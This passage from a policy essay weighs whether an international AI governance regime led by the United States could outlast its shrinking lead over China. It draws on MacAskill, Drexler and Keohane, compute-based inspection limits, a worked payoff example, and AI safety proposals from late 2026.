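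AI's growing role in AI research also favours the leader. METR, an independent evaluator, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*). It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. A company with better models and more chips can run more of this research, though others can still catch up by copying its methods.

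Two other signs point to the US lead closing. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), Chinese companies could be renting the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips abroad by the end of 2027, up from 1 million in 2026, although Washington is trying to stop this. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) says that China's rapid expansion of its power supply could help it narrow the gap.

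The newer evidence suggests the lead is widening, but much of it comes from a single autumn, and a few months earlier many observers expected the lead to narrow. Anyone designing a regime now would have to allow for either outcome.

### Months against years

The IMF's 2010 reform took 61 months to come into force after its governors approved it, almost seven times as long as a nine-month AI lead. Even the transfer of the internet's naming system, which involved far fewer governments, took 30 months.

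This comparison can mislead, because a lead of only months can last for years. The United States has been months ahead for about three years, so negotiators would already have had longer than seven months. But a small lead could disappear quickly if American developers slowed down or someone stole their models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. A 90-day wait by American companies alone would use up a third of a nine-month lead, but if Chinese companies waited too, the lead would not change. A founder can therefore restrain itself in this way without falling behind only while it has a large enough lead, or when the follower agrees to the same limits.

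Fixed review dates suit slow changes, but MacAskill's interim terms could outlast several generations of models. It might be better to call a conference as soon as a rival came within, say, three months of the founder. Members would then need to agree on how to measure the gap. Kimi fell from fourth to twelfth when the test changed, which suggests how much they could disagree about its size.

### What would still hold once the models were equal?

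Keohane argues that governments obey a regime's rules because cheating would lose them later gains. Once a follower has equally good models, access to the founder's models is no longer one of those gains. Protection from accidents and from terrorists using AI would still be valuable, and might become more so as more countries acquired dangerous systems. But Keohane's argument also assumes that the victims of cheating can punish it later. If a year of secret training could give one state a lasting military advantage, other states might be unable to punish it afterward.

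Members would have a reason to keep the regime because the work of building it would already be done. As with NATO's assets, some parts would be more adaptable than others. Inspectors, secure communications and procedures for reporting accidents could work between equals. A system for supplying the founder's models to countries that lacked their own would have little further use, and the models would soon be out of date.

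A small group of suppliers could keep some influence for longer. MacAskill's list of founding countries includes the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because advanced chips depend on their companies. A country that matched American models might still need these suppliers' equipment to run enough copies. But the group could not withhold models that others gave away. If open-weight models stayed only four months behind the leading ones, a country outside the regime could soon have much of what members had.

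Equality in AI would also leave at least two states able to lead. As Snidal argued, a few states can maintain a regime together. But the United States and China are military rivals, unlike most of the states that kept postwar trade open.

Network effects are fairly weak for AI models. A business can often change its AI supplier without asking its customers to change theirs, so no model locks in its users as the internet's root zone file does. Network effects could be stronger for common standards. A safety certificate that 60 governments accept saves a developer more trouble than one that six accept, and would do so even if the best developer were Chinese. However, China might promote a competing certificate through the AI organisation it is founding, and either certificate could be worth having if it had enough users.

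Shared monitoring depends least on the founder's lead, because equal powers have at least as much reason to check each other. But it is hard to know what to look for. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025. That is about 1/240 of MacAskill's limit, yet the model roughly matched the best American model from seven months earlier. Inspectors looking only for training runs above his limit would have missed it. His project could lower the limit but would then have to inspect many more developers.

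Inspectors also have to be quick. If they need six months to discover a secret training run that could put a state decisively ahead in three months, the other members will learn about it too late. Delay matters less in a trade dispute, where a government can usually repair most of the damage from a year of illegal tariffs.

### One regime at two speeds

An invented example shows how much the speed of catching up matters. A follower joins a regime that limits its training of AI models, so it loses opportunities worth 20 a year. In return, it gets access to the founder's models. This access is worth 40 a year at first, but its value falls steadily to zero as the follower catches up. The follower also gains security from the regime's inspections and defences. Members have to build these up, so their value starts at zero and rises by 5 each year until it reaches 30 a year.

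| Follower's net gain in year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead lost in one year | 20 | −15 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Lead lost in ten years | 20 | 21 | 22 | 24 | 26 | 10 |

If the lead takes ten years to disappear, the follower gains from membership throughout. A review in year 5 would also come while the founder's models were still worth 20 a year to the follower, so both sides would have something to trade. They could agree on a new division of votes before the follower was strong enough to ignore the old one.

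If the lead disappears in one year, the follower has models as good as the leader's before the regime can offer much security. Over the next three years, it would lose 30 in total by staying. Staying would not bring it a net gain until year 8, counted from the loss of the lead, and only if it valued later gains as highly as present ones. It would probably leave, and might apply to rejoin when the inspections worked better. The five-year review would come four years after the loss of the lead, too late to affect the decision to leave.

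With these numbers, the lead has to last at least four years, because security takes that long to reach the 20 that members give up by joining. If members built it twice as fast, two years would be enough. If inspections and defences worth 20 were ready when the follower joined, the regime could survive however quickly the founder lost its lead. The founder would therefore do best to use its lead to build the parts of the regime that do not depend on the lead, and to begin them before it had agreement on everything else.

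### Would equals have more reason to cooperate?

Parity between the United States and China might make the regime easier to keep. While the United States is ahead, some Americans can hope to win outright, and China can see every proposed limit as a way to keep it behind. At parity, neither side could count on winning. In Drexler's numbers, a race at even odds has an expected value of zero, compared with 95 for mutual security. He adds in *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that secret projects, unpredictable advances and untested weapons make justified confidence in victory almost impossible. Governments could keep competing while their analysts prepared a defensive alternative, then turn to it when the danger became obvious.

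But mutual security may be worth far less than 95. Drexler assumes that advanced AI can make defence much stronger than attack and make inspections reliable, and no government has tested either assumption at the scale he has in mind. If mutual security were worth only 20, racing would look better to any state that put its chance of winning above 60 per cent. Governments often overestimate their chances in a conflict, so both sides could believe their chances were that high.

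The founder's privileges would also cause trouble. Under MacAskill's plan, China could join only as a later member. Even if it bought all the equity available to later members, it would hold 23 per cent, less than half the American share, and the United States could block any amendment. China waited years for votes in the IMF, but it has been far less patient with rules that limit its forces.

A regime that mainly sold access to American models would be unlikely to outlast the American lead, but one that gave rivals reliable protection from each other might survive if they had built that protection before the lead ended.

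### What if the lead becomes permanent?

Followers might never catch up. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, describe how the first project to build AGI could use it to speed up research and soon have superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other countries and prevent anyone else from developing a rival system, which would in effect make it a world government. They call this speculative and say it depends on how fast AI progresses, for how long, and how much the project still needs outsiders.

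METR's estimate supports the idea that AI can speed up AI research, but doubling the pace falls far short of world domination. If domination did follow, the regime might last indefinitely because its founder would never lose power. Its partners would have to worry about a founder that nobody could restrain.

MacAskill and Hadshar think that a coalition would reduce the danger of a leader turning the project into a dictatorship. If each democratic leader had a 20 per cent chance of trying this, and four leaders had to agree, the chance that all four would try would be 0.2⁴, or 0.16 per cent. This calculation treats the leaders as independent, although one crisis or political movement could affect several countries together. It also assumes that each leader can stop the others. Where MacAskill's rules let the United States decide alone, the chance would still be 20 per cent.

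His shutdown switches and divided weights are meant to deal with this, since they do not depend on votes. They could prevent an American government from taking over the project's models, but might not stop it from training similar ones in its own data centres, especially if it already had the project's engineers and methods.

The two dangers also call for different voting rules. MacAskill and Hadshar want to fix each country's votes so that no country can gain power by rapidly creating digital citizens. But fixed votes would make it harder to admit a rival of equal strength on equal terms. MacAskill and Hadshar see time limits as a way to escape bad early choices, but a review several years after AGI might come when the founder no longer needs anyone's consent.

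The other countries would have more influence before then. Forethought lists threats they could make, such as withholding chipmaking equipment, supplying it to China, or closing their markets to American AI. These threats would weaken if AI helped the United States replace its suppliers. In Drexler's terms, partners have to secure their protections before the leader puts its chance of winning above 97.5 per cent, because after that it would rather race than accept limits.

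### What is on offer in late 2026?

American policy so far looks more like separate deals with favoured partners than like self-binding. Gizmodo's *Trump Administration Wants to Achieve ‘Pax Silica’ Through AI* describes an American-led coalition with Israel, Singapore, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Britain to protect supplies of minerals, chips and other AI inputs. The coalition could give the United States and its partners joint control over chips, but its stated purpose is to secure the chip supply, not to limit what the United States does with the chips.

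Allies also have to ask for the best models. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in July the European Union was negotiating with Anthropic for access to Mythos, one of its most advanced models, while Washington ran an improvised licensing system at home. Europeans have few alternatives. American private investment in AI was about $286 billion in 2025, more than 23 times China's reported figure, which leaves out much state money. Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers could approach the American total.

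In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing warnings of serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the Call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed it. Its warning system could still be useful to later agreements, because countries would want such warnings whoever led in AI.

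AI companies have proposed stronger limits than governments have accepted. In January Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, favoured limited rules until there was better evidence of danger. By November he wanted compulsory outside tests and government power to block risky training, though he still opposed a general pause. On 30 November, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and prove their safeguards before passing each one. They suggested measuring this by how well a model predicts text. Four days later Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers could easily game this measure, but offered to work with Altman and Brockman.

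Unlike the Paris Call, these proposals would restrain the leaders. But the proposals come from American companies, and an agreement among those companies alone would let Chinese developers catch up while the Americans waited. To prevent that, the US government would have to offer China something in return for accepting the same limits.
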